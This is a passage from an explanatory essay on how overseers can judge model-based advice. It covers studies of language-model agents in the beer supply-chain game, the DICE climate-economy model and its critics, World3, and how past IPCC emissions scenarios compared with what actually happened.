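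The 80% figure compares averages, and the students' average doesn't represent a typical team well. Long and colleagues excluded one team that had costs of $208,920. The other 11 teams' costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735. The best AI setup's costs were 62% below that median and slightly below those of the best student team. Much of the AI agents' advantage came from avoiding the very high costs that a few student teams had.

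Small changes to the setup could have large effects. The researchers tried telling the agents to minimise the weighted average of storage and backlog costs instead of total costs. They describe the effect on the more advanced models as negligible, but in their results table the Qwen agents' average cost rose from 728 to 1,236 dollars. Telling agents what customers had bought that week cut costs for every model, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied made the advanced models do worse than with that week's figure alone. An overseer who approves an AI adviser is therefore approving the model with a particular set of instructions and data, and would have to test it again if those changed.

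### The same game, different results

Long and colleagues then looked at how much the results varied between identical games, using a longer version of 25 weeks.

| Setup | Average cost (dollars) | Most expensive of 30 games (dollars) | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
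| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A company that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could easily see a game cost more than twice that average, even when demand was ordinary.

The researchers call the underlying pattern *agent bullwhip*. Let $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ be the order that firm $k$ places in week $t$ of game $r$, with the firms numbered upwards from the retailer. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its order in the same week varies from game to game:

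$$\sigma_{k,t}^2 = \operatorname{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)$$

It occurs when this variance grows up the chain ($\sigma_{k,t}^2 > \sigma_{k-1,t}^2$) or over time ($\sigma_{k,t+1}^2 > \sigma_{k,t}^2$). Both happened with the Qwen agents. In week 15, the retailer's order was almost the same in every game, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The pattern appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents must have created the variation themselves.

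A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the chain amplifies these small differences. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which every firm counts all the beer it has on order. Each firm tries to have $m$ weeks' worth of expected sales in store or on the way, and updates its expectations at the rate $\theta$ from Sterman's rule. Each step up the chain then multiplies the variance by at least

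$$\Gamma = 1 + 2m\theta + \frac{2m^2\theta^2}{2-\theta}$$

With a two-week delay, a standard choice of $m$ is 3. If $\theta$ is 0.2, then $\Gamma$ is 2.6, and the variance of random changes in the retailer's orders grows at least 17-fold by the time they reach the factory, three steps away. Counting the supply line prevents the double ordering in the worked example, but it doesn't prevent this amplification.

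Long and colleagues asked the models for each order 10 times, then 100 times, and used the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely between games. They concluded that the models had no stable way of managing inventory, so combining their answers could not produce one.

### Spending limits and further training

The spending limit stopped agents from spending more than twice the total customer demand. In the 25-week game, it cut the Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and the cost of the worst game by 45%. In the 20-week game, it cut the average by only 3%. Costs fell more for weaker models, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick.

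A limit like this is very useful to an overseer because a computer can enforce it without anyone understanding the orders, but it catches only extreme ones. In the worked example, customers buy 96 cases over 12 weeks, so the limit would be 192. The manager who ignores the supply line and the manager who counts it both order 108 cases, so the limit would affect neither of them. A cap on each weekly order would be worse, because a cap of 16 would block the sensible order of 20 in week 1. Whoever sets a limit also has to know roughly what demand will be. In a real market, a limit based on last year's sales could block orders just when customers want more.

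Further training worked better. The researchers had Qwen play many simulated games with randomly generated demand, then adjusted the model so that it was more likely to repeat decisions from the cheaper games. On the standard test, where demand jumps from four cases to eight, its average cost fell by 40%, from $1,585 to $952. Its worst game after training cost less than its average game before.

This depended on training one model on the experience of all four firms. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Real supply chains are usually made up of separate companies that don't share their accounts, so the version that failed may be easier to set up in practice.

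### AI agents make the human mistake too

Lower costs don't prove that AI agents understand the supply line. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 20-week games with two DeepSeek models and two GPT models, 32 times per setup. In every setup, orders swung more widely the further up the chain they were placed. The researchers fitted a version of Sterman's rule to the agents' orders and found that all the models gave too little weight to beer already on its way.

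This is compatible with the large savings that Long and colleagues found. In the games without shared information, the median variance of the AI agents' orders was between 12 and 23, depending on the model, compared with 20 and 31 in two groups of people. The means were much further apart, at 29 to 58 for the AI agents and more than 1,000 for both human groups, because a few people ordered wildly. The AI agents seem to make the same mistake as people, but with far fewer extreme failures.

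Jiang and colleagues also tried putting one stronger model into a team of weaker ones. When it ran the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, its own firm's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. The wholesaler's managers would conclude from their own accounts that the new AI was an improvement, and would need to see the whole chain's costs to know otherwise. With stronger models in all four positions, total costs fell by 35% for DeepSeek and 12% for GPT.

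In tests by Jiang and colleagues, all four models ordered more steadily when every agent could see the whole chain's inventories. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found this benefit in only two of 11 models. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because Zhang and colleagues set a stricter threshold that three of the four results from Jiang and colleagues would have failed. Zhang and colleagues also tested older models and avoided those built for step-by-step reasoning. It is too early to promise an overseer that sharing more data will steady an AI-run supply chain.

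### What replaying the game can reveal

An overseer can learn little from a single order without also knowing what is in stock and what is on its way. An average over many games shows whether an adviser tends to do well, even if the overseer can't follow its reasoning. But the average is also the figure most likely to appear in a sales presentation, and it hides individual games with results bad enough that they could ruin a company.

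Those games show up in the spread of results if there are enough replays. A failure that happens in one game out of 20 has about a one in five chance of not appearing in 30 games. An overseer who worries about rare disasters would want hundreds of replays, which are easy to run with AI agents and a simulated chain.

But bad advice can also have a narrow spread. The manager who ignores the supply line follows a fixed rule, so replaying those 12 weeks would produce the same bad orders every time. The overseer needs the average to judge whether the adviser is good and the spread to judge whether it is dependable. Both figures also describe only the situations that were simulated. Long and colleagues measured the spread mostly with one pattern of demand, so their measurements don't show how the agents would cope if a supplier went bankrupt.

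Replays work so well here because the beer game is completely defined by its rules. Anyone can look up how long a delivery takes and what a missing case costs, and start again from week 1. The Dutch hospital in the waiting-list example had no such rules for how many more patients family doctors would send, so anyone simulating it would have had to guess. Using AI agents to play the doctors might not solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that language models often get the direction of a human response right but misjudge how much people differ. If the simulated doctors are too alike, the range of outcomes could look much narrower than it really is.

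## DICE, a climate-economy model small enough to read

Unlike the beer game, the climate and the world economy have no known set of rules, and nobody can replay a century. For more than 30 years, economists have written their best guesses at those rules as equations, and governments have used the results as advice. When the equations are public, an overseer can inspect everything the advice depends on, which isn't possible with most human advisers or AI systems.

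In *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2011) defined an *integrated assessment model* (IAM) as one that brings knowledge from two or more fields into a single framework. In climate policy, an IAM usually links a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The economy's emissions warm the planet, and the warming harms the economy, in a feedback loop with delays that can last decades or centuries.

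*Model confirmation in climate economics* (Millner and McDermott, 2016) describes two main types of these models. A *cost-benefit* model puts a money value on both climate damage and the cost of avoiding it, then searches for the policy that best balances the two. A government could use one to decide how much warming to accept. A *detailed process* model represents energy, and often land use, much more closely. It usually starts from a limit set outside the model, such as 2°C of warming, and searches for a cheap way to stay below it.

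The extra detail makes a model harder to read and run. Grubb, Wieners and Yang (2021), in *Modeling myths*, note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, has largely replaced cost-benefit models with detailed ones in its assessments of emission cuts. But critics often call the detailed models black boxes. Researchers at Grubb's institute extended their detailed model so that clean technologies got cheaper as people used them. The new version was so complex and unstable that nobody used it after one study.

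Nordhaus's DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is a cost-benefit model and is much smaller. It dates from around 1990 and helped win Nordhaus a Nobel prize. The current version, DICE-2023, appears in Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. Their 2023 working paper with the same title gives more of the numbers and reports that a PC can run 11 500-year scenarios in 12 seconds.

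### From output to warming and back

DICE moves forward in five-year steps. In each step, the world economy produces

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

where $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is population and $A$ is productivity. The modellers set the paths of population and productivity in advance. Climate damage destroys a share $\Omega$ of this output, and cutting emissions uses up a share $\Lambda$ of what remains, which leaves

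$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,Y$$

People consume part of $Q$ and invest the rest, which adds to capital.

Emissions of carbon dioxide are

$$E = (\sigma Y + E_{\text{land}})(1-\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of carbon dioxide per dollar of output and $E_{\text{land}}$ is emissions from land use. $\sigma$ falls by about 1.5% a year at first, even with no climate policy. The last term, $\mu$, is the share of emissions that policy prevents, and it is the main thing a government wants advice about.

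DICE-2023 splits the stock of carbon dioxide that people have added to the air into four parts, which drain at different speeds:

$$\Delta R_i = \xi_i E - \frac{R_i}{\alpha\,\tau_i}$$

The first term is the inflow and the second is the outflow. $\xi_i$ is the share of emissions that goes into part $i$, and $\tau_i$ sets how slowly that part drains. $\alpha$ rises as carbon builds up in the oceans and on land, so the parts drain more slowly. Earlier versions of DICE left this effect out.

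Warming depends on how many times carbon dioxide has doubled. Each doubling traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by 3°C. About 1.7°C arrives within a couple of decades, but the other 1.3°C depends on the deep ocean and takes centuries. If carbon dioxide doubled overnight and stayed there, the equations would give 1.8°C of warming after 20 years and only 2.2°C after 100, so someone who judged the policy after 20 years would miss more than a third of the eventual warming.

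The *damage function* turns warming into lost output:

$$\Omega = \psi\,T^2$$

$T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius above its 1765 level. In the 2016 version of DICE, $\psi$ was 0.00236, according to *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*. Warming of 3°C therefore cost 0.00236 × 3², or 2.1% of output. In DICE-2023, $\psi$ is 0.003467 and the same warming costs 3.1%.

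Barrage and Nordhaus got the 3.1% by adding three estimates. A review of published damage studies gave 1.6%, a study of tipping points gave 1%, and they used their own judgement to add 0.5% for impacts that the studies leave out.

The cost of cutting emissions is

$$\Lambda = \theta\,\mu^{2.6}$$

where $\theta$ is the share of output that it would take to eliminate emissions completely. It starts at 11% in 2020 and falls to 2.7% by 2100. Because of the exponent, the easy cuts are cheap. Preventing half of all emissions in 2020 would have cost 1.8% of output, and preventing the other half would have cost another 9%.

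Finally, DICE adds up the welfare of everyone in every period:

$$W = \sum_t L_t\,\frac{c_t^{\,1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\,\Pi_t$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption per person, $\eta$ determines how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and $\Pi_t$ is a weight that shrinks for later periods. A computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that maximizes $W$.

In Barrage and Nordhaus's main results, the best path prevents 39% of emissions in 2050 and 84% in 2100. The planet warms by 2.6°C by 2100 on that path, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. Anyone with a calculator can check the damage on the best path. Multiplying 0.003467 by 2.6² gives 2.3% of output, which matches the figure that Barrage and Nordhaus report.

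### What a loss in 100 years is worth today

Most of the benefit of cutting emissions arrives long after the cost. To compare the two, economists shrink future gains and losses by a *discount rate*, which a standard formula builds from three numbers:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

$\delta$ is how much less people's welfare counts for each year they live further in the future. $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ is the same number as in the welfare sum. If future people are richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them, so a higher $g$ raises the rate.

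*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) compares the values used in two studies. Nordhaus set $\delta$ at 1.5% and $\eta$ at 2, to match returns in financial markets. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics published in 2007, set $\delta$ close to zero and $\eta$ at 1, arguing that it is unethical to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the discount rate is 4.5% with Nordhaus's values and 1.5% with Stern's.

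Suppose a flood will do $1 million of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, preventing it is worth $1,000,000 / 1.015¹⁰⁰ today, or about $226,000. At 4.5%, it is worth about $12,000. Two advisers who agreed completely about the flood could differ 18-fold on how much to spend preventing it.

This also affects the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, added up over all future years and discounted to today. Governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. The last column of the table gives the DICE-2023 estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020.

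| Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years | Social cost of carbon (2019 dollars per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 | 485 |
| 2% | $138,000 | 176 |
| 3% | $52,000 | 87 |
| 4% | $20,000 | 49 |
| 5% | $7,600 | 32 |

With their preferred discounting, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 under current policies and $50 on the best path. Their discount rate starts at 4.5% a year and declines. The starting rate is a riskless return of 2% plus half of a 5% risk premium, because they assume that investments in cutting emissions share about half of the economy's risk. That assumption accounts for more than half of the starting rate, and they admit that the evidence for it is thin.

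Lowering the discount rate changes the recommended warming too. A 2°C limit fails the cost-benefit test under the main assumptions, but passes with either a 2% discount rate or an alternative damage function in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9%.

I wouldn't make much of the difference between 2.6°C and 2°C, even under the main assumptions. Compared with current policies, the optimal 2.6°C path adds $119.7 trillion to the present value of the world's consumption, and the 2°C path adds $107.3 trillion. The $12.4 trillion gap is about 0.2% of the total present value of consumption. A minister who heard only that the optimum was 2.6°C might think a 2°C limit would be an expensive mistake, even though the two are almost equally good in the model's results.

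### "Close to useless"

Pindyck concluded that IAMs are "close to useless" for analysing policy, because modellers can choose the discount rate, the damage function and other inputs so freely that they can get almost any answer. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) called that verdict generous, because a computer model can give one economist's opinion an air of scientific authority.

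The main target of criticism was the damage function, which Pindyck described as "made up out of thin air". No theory implies that damage should rise with the square of temperature. Economists have studied how output responds to hot years, but nobody has observed an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming. Pindyck pointed out that someone who expected damage to rise faster could just as easily use the cube.

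I try this in the next table. I calculated the cubic curve myself, setting it to match DICE-2023 at 3°C. The last column uses the alternative damage function.

| Warming | DICE-2016 | DICE-2023 | Cubic curve | Alternative function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C (about 2020's level) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9% |
| 4.5°C | 4.8% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 36% |

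At 2020's level of warming, DICE-2023 and the cubic curve differ by 0.3% of world output, which would be very hard to detect among the effects of recessions, wars and a pandemic. At 6°C they differ by an eighth of world output. The two forecasts for the clinic's waiting list had the same problem.

Some modellers reply that they can assign probabilities to the uncertain numbers and run the model thousands of times. Pindyck answers that nobody knows the right probabilities either, or the right shape of the curve, so the exercise only averages guesses.

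"Thin air" seems too harsh for DICE-2023 at moderate warming, where half of the estimated loss comes from published studies. But those studies generally leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. Such studies can also be wrong, and an influential 2024 damage estimate was later withdrawn. Above 4°C, Barrage and Nordhaus largely agree with Pindyck. They warn that the evidence is very limited and that their function is not well suited to that much warming.

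### Catastrophes

In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) argue that better damage estimates would not be enough. They distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where people don't. In their view, climate change involves deep uncertainty about outcomes that could include the displacement of billions of people, and a model that maximises average welfare can't handle this.

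DICE's welfare formula shows part of the difficulty. In the working paper, $\eta$ is 1.5, so a person's welfare is $-2/\sqrt{c}$. If normal consumption is 1, normal welfare is −2. If consumption collapses to one ten-thousandth of normal, welfare falls to −200. A 1% chance of that collapse lowers average welfare to −3.98, the same as if consumption were certain to be about a quarter of normal. By this formula, people should give up about three-quarters of everything they consume to remove a 1% risk, and even more if the collapse were deeper. The answer depends almost entirely on the probability and depth of the worst case, which are what people know least about.

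The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this result in 2009. As Stern and colleagues report, Nordhaus replied that the problem disappears if the risk grows slowly enough and the discount rate is high enough. Weitzman answered that no plausible discount rate would remove it. The problem does not arise in standard DICE because the model calculates a single path with no chance of collapse.

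Other economists have added some of the risk back to DICE. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes an extension with five tipping points that can trigger one another, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Including these tipping points raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The modellers still had to supply probabilities for the tipping points, so the extension accounts for risk but not for deep uncertainty.

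Stern and colleagues prefer what they call a guardrail approach. Governments ask what would prevent the most extreme damage, check that the cost is acceptable, and set a limit accordingly, as they did in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which commits them to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. This approach makes sense to me when nobody can estimate the worst case. But somebody still has to decide what cost is acceptable, and the two sides also disagree about that. Stern and colleagues think the Paris limits are affordable, while Barrage and Nordhaus call 1.5°C infeasible because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years.

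### Power stations last for decades

Grubb and colleagues criticise how DICE calculates the cost of cutting emissions. The cost in any year depends on that year's cuts and not on what people did before. In the model, a world that had built nothing but coal plants could switch to clean power as cheaply as one that had spent 30 years preparing. Costs also fall over time whether or not anyone invests in clean technology, which makes it cheaper to delay cuts. On the best path in the 2016 version, emissions drop at first, then rise until 2050, and don't reach zero until 2130.

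Real energy systems have inertia, because power stations, buildings and railways last for decades. Grubb and colleagues estimate that major transitions usually take 20 to 40 years. Early investment also makes later emissions cuts cheaper. The average cost of solar power fell by a factor of five in the decade after 2010, largely because countries bought so much of it. That put it below what many institutions had predicted in 2011 and 2012 for 2030.

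To see how much this matters, they changed DICE's cost equation to something like

$$\Lambda = a\,\mu^{\theta_A} + b\left(\frac{d\mu}{dt}\right)^{\theta_B}$$

The first term is the usual cost of keeping emissions down. The second is the one-time cost of changing quickly. In the most extreme case, all of the cost is transitional. With the same modest damage function, the best policy is then to spend about 0.3% of output on cutting emissions at the start, more than five times as much as in the original model, and warming stays below 2.3°C.

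This is a very large effect from a term that most debates about DICE had ignored. The effect depends on how much of the real cost is transitional, which Grubb and colleagues put at between half and all. They present this as a claim for further research. Earlier theoretical work they cite found that learning through use doesn't always favour faster cuts, because it can still be worth waiting for prices to fall.

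In DICE-2023, the share of emissions prevented can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years. This limit rules out a sudden change in the energy system, but early cuts still don't make later ones cheaper.

### Nordhaus's defence, and the revisions

Nordhaus acknowledged that the damage estimates were uncertain, writing in 2011 that knowledge of climate damage was "very meager". Barrage and Nordhaus argue that a model isn't supposed to copy the world exactly. If the question is how to trade consumption today against future consumption, a small model can make the choice clearer than a large one.

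They have also changed the model as the evidence changed. In the 2016 version, the best path reached about 3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 2.6°C in the 2023 version. In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, Nordhaus put the cost at $31 a tonne for 2015, less than half the $66 in DICE-2023, although inflation and the later year account for part of the rise.

*Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reached the conclusion in its title using the 2013 version of DICE. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello, Dasgupta and co-workers, 2023) estimated damage from models of physical impacts, such as those on land and coasts. It found losses of 10% to 12% of output at 3°C of warming and, with mid-range assumptions, optimal warming below 2°C.

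A supporter of DICE can take this as evidence that the method works, since better inputs led to better advice. Stern and colleagues argue instead that the answer is of little use if plausible changes to the inputs can move it from more than 3°C to less than 2°C. I think both are partly right. The revisions show that the model can be updated with new evidence, but a government that followed its advice in 2016 would have aimed for too much warming by the modellers' own later estimate.

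Supporters also argue that people who reject models must rely on experts, whose mental models nobody can inspect, and that it is better to write the assumptions down. Pindyck replies that the equations in an IAM are only the modeller's opinion, so it would be more honest to ask a range of experts and use something simple and transparent to organise their answers.

Pindyck's argument that the damage function is arbitrary is a good reason not to treat DICE's output as a measurement, but a weaker reason not to write equations. He could show the problem because Nordhaus had published the function in a single line. An expert who simply announced that 3°C of warming was acceptable would have been much harder to criticise.

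### Testing one part against history

Nobody can test DICE's predictions for 2100, but some parts of the model can be checked against the past. Millner and McDermott tested the part that predicts economic growth. Growth matters a great deal in DICE because richer people emit more and because faster growth raises the discount rate. With a $\delta$ of 1% and an $\eta$ of 2, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today if consumption grows by 1% a year, and about 70 cents if it grows by 2%.

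They used American data from 1870 to 2010 to test how well the growth equations would have worked for forecasting. They fitted the equations to the years from 1870 to 1920, then predicted the rest of the century. They gave the model every advantage, including the actual figures for later labour supply. The equations fitted the first 50 years well, but the forecast was much too low, because nothing in the data before 1920 indicated that productivity would surge after the Second World War.

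A bad result from one starting year could be luck, so they repeated the test for every year from 1900 to 1980, fitting the previous 30 years and predicting the next 30. In most cases, actual growth fell outside the predicted range. Over 50 years, the forecasts did well after the war and badly before it. Somebody who had tested only the most recent 60 years would have been too confident in the forecasts.

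The test covered only the United States, which had an unusual century. Millner and McDermott also tried two more elaborate growth models but couldn't estimate them properly, couldn't get stable predictions from them, or both, so they had no better replacement to offer. Their result is still a serious warning about the range of futures an adviser should consider, because the 1920 forecast would have looked reasonable at the time.

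They praised DICE for making the test possible. PAGE and FUND, the two other cost-benefit models that the US government used, take economic growth from outside scenarios, which nobody can test in this way beforehand. An overseer should therefore be careful about preferring a model with no known failures, because it may be one that nobody could test. Even in DICE, nobody could test the damage function, because the world had not yet warmed enough.

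### In the hands of government

A group of US agencies ran DICE, PAGE and FUND in 2010 and settled on a social cost of carbon of $21 a tonne. In 2013, newer versions of the models raised it to $33. The group couldn't resolve the argument about discounting, and according to Pindyck, it chose a mid-range discount rate of 3% for its central estimate without taking a position on whether that was right.

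In 2017 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the estimates no longer reflected the latest research and recommended improving their science, transparency and treatment of uncertainty. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* describes GIVE, an open-source model built to follow that advice. GIVE's average estimate is $185 a tonne at a 2% discount rate, with a range from $44 to $413. The official figure at the time was $51.

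DICE-2023 gives $176 at the same discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus found that several recent estimates are similarly close when they use the same discount rate. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the models could still contain the same mistake. Millner and McDermott thought the models used for policy were too alike and advised governments to compare models with really different structures.

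Political decisions have changed the official number at least as much as research has. Stern and colleagues report that the US government's 2016 estimate for the year 2030 was about $50 a tonne, and that the first Trump administration used variants of the same models to reduce it to $8. It then cited the lower figure to justify weaker limits on coal plants. In January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the group of agencies and withdrew its estimates.

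### What readers could and couldn't settle

Because DICE's equations were public, outsiders could test the model, which made some errors possible to find and fix. Cai reports that Folini and colleagues compared the climate part of DICE-2016 with full-scale climate models and found that Nordhaus had calibrated it badly. Reading the equations alone would not have revealed this. DICE-2023 has a new carbon cycle, in which the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of emissions as carbon builds up. Barrage and Nordhaus say it still does poorly for extremely large releases of carbon.

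A reader can also catch a misleading summary. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the 2023 damage coefficient as almost twice the 2016 one, but it is only about 1.5 times as large (0.003467 versus 0.00236). The discrepancy changes none of the results, but an overseer who had only the written advice could not have noticed it.

The arguments about carbon could be settled because physicists had better models to compare DICE with. No such standard exists for damage at 5°C. The size of the transitional costs is harder to settle than the arguments about carbon but easier than damage at 5°C, since economists get more evidence each year as solar prices fall.

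Data cannot settle how much a person born in 2100 should count. In a survey of experts that Cai cites, the median recommended discount rate was 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so one expert might easily choose 1% and another 4%. Using DICE-2023, the first would put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $485 and the second at $49, even if both had read every equation in the model.

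## World3 and emissions scenarios compared with what happened

Nobody can check DICE's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some long-range models are old enough to compare the early decades of their projections with what happened. The most famous is World3, which a team at MIT built for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

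World3 treats the world as a single region. Its main stocks are population, industrial capital (such as factories and machines), farmland, nonrenewable resources, and long-lasting pollution. Two amplifying loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build more factories. Scarce resources, food shortages and pollution counteract this growth, but only after a delay.

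World3's standard run assumes no major change in how people behave. Industry uses up the easiest resources first, and extracting the rest takes more and more capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Eventually factories wear out faster than people replace them, and output falls. Farms depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls too and the death rate rises. This is *overshoot*, growth beyond the level that the system can support. Delays make the overshoot worse, because children born in the good years have children of their own decades later, and pollution can take years to do its harm.

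### Same beginning, different endings

Nordhaus, who later built DICE, wrote the best-known attack on this kind of model, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). The paper directly criticized World3's predecessor, built by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester. Nordhaus complained that none of the model's relationships came from data. The model also left out technological progress and the way rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute. Forrester and colleagues replied that Nordhaus had judged equations one at a time when they only made sense together. World3 drew on more data than its predecessor but had a similar structure and met similar objections.

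Researchers have compared World3's scenarios with later data. A *scenario* is a projection that holds only if its stated assumptions do. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, tested three scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, tested four scenarios against more recent data.

| World3 scenario | Main assumption | Ending |
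|---|---|---|
| Standard run | No major change | Collapse, mainly from scarce resources |
| Doubled resources | As above, with twice the resources | Collapse, mainly from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Very fast technological progress | Growth stops, with a milder decline |
| Stabilised world | New technology and deliberate limits on growth | A steady state |

Herrington found that two scenarios fitted the data best, the one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with comprehensive technology, which does not. The four scenarios had barely separated by 2020, so half a century of data was not enough to show which one the world was following.

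A simpler case shows why. Suppose the world uses 10 units of a metal this year and its use grows by 3% a year. After $t$ years, total use is

$$\frac{10\,(1.03^t - 1)}{0.03}$$

If the ground holds 1,000 units of metal, they run out after 47 years, and if it holds 2,000, they run out after 66. Annual use over the first 46 years is the same in both cases, and would be the same with an endless supply. A model fitted to those 46 years would therefore match the data very well without showing how much metal was left.

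*Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted World3's settings to fit the data more closely. The new version still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. This shows that the original result didn't depend on one particular choice of settings, but it is only a weak test of the predicted collapse, because the data come from years of growth and the feedback loops that cause the decline were already in the equations.

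The lack of a collapse so far doesn't refute World3 either. Its scenarios separate mainly after 2020, so the next 20 years should be a much harder test of the model than the last 50 were.

### A good total from bad parts

The detailed models behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios have a shorter but far more precise record. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared four generations of scenarios with emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year until 2018. They rose above the range of the 1990 set but stayed well inside the ranges of the three later sets, usually near the middle. The researchers concluded that the scenarios had not systematically overestimated or underestimated global emissions.

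That is a respectable result for projections that cover up to three decades, but the regional projections were less accurate. Most scenarios overestimated emissions growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and underestimated it everywhere else, notably in China and India, so the errors partly cancelled out in the global total.

In this invented example, two groups of countries each start by emitting 10 billion tonnes a year. In the scenario, the rich group's emissions grow by 1% a year and the other group's by 2%. The rich group's actual emissions stay flat, and the other group's grow by 2.6% a year.

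| Billion tonnes a year | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, year 28 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Other countries, year 28 | 17.4 | 20.5 |
| World, year 28 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| World, year 56, if the trends continue | 47.8 | 52.1 |

An overseer who checked only the world total after 28 years would find it almost perfect because the groups' errors nearly cancel, but advice about where to cut emissions would have been wrong from the start. By year 56 the errors no longer cancel, because the faster-growing group makes up a growing share of the total.

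The models greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar panels would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

| Annual fall in cost | Cost after 10 years, if it starts at 100 |
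|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (upper limit of the projections) | 54 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

When nearly 3,000 projections all err in the same direction, the range between them does not measure the uncertainty. *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the models' near-term projections also consistently underestimated the growth of renewables, including solar and wind power, even in scenarios with policies strict enough to limit warming to 2°C.

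Such a large mistake barely affected total emissions because solar panels supplied only around 1% of the world's energy in 2020. A scenario could underestimate solar power and still overestimate clean energy overall. Pedersen and colleagues found that nuclear power fell short of what most scenarios assumed. Energy from all non-fossil sources grew by 1.7% a year, while the 1992 scenarios had projected between 2.8% and 4.9%.

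These models would have served a government well for predicting global emissions in 2020, but not for deciding whether to invest in solar power in 2010. Pedersen and colleagues warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and that past accuracy is little proof of future accuracy.

### The highest-emissions scenario

Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four standard paths for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would be trapping by 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and a huge expansion of coal. Those assumptions seemed less strange at the time because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

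RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, so its designers never meant it as a best guess. Some research papers called it "business as usual" anyway. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) blames this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The scenario's assumptions were public, but a later reader could easily mistake a worst case for a forecast.

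For a while the data seemed to support that reading. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, and critics complained that the scenarios didn't go high enough. Then growth slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium path. An overseer who in 2012 chose the scenario that best fit recent emissions could well have chosen RCP8.5, which modellers have now dropped.

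Two scientists argued in 2017 that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely". Defenders of the extreme scenario that assumed this increase answered that it shows risks that appear only at high warming. They also pointed out that warming can release carbon stored in nature, so lower human emissions might still lead to a very hot planet.

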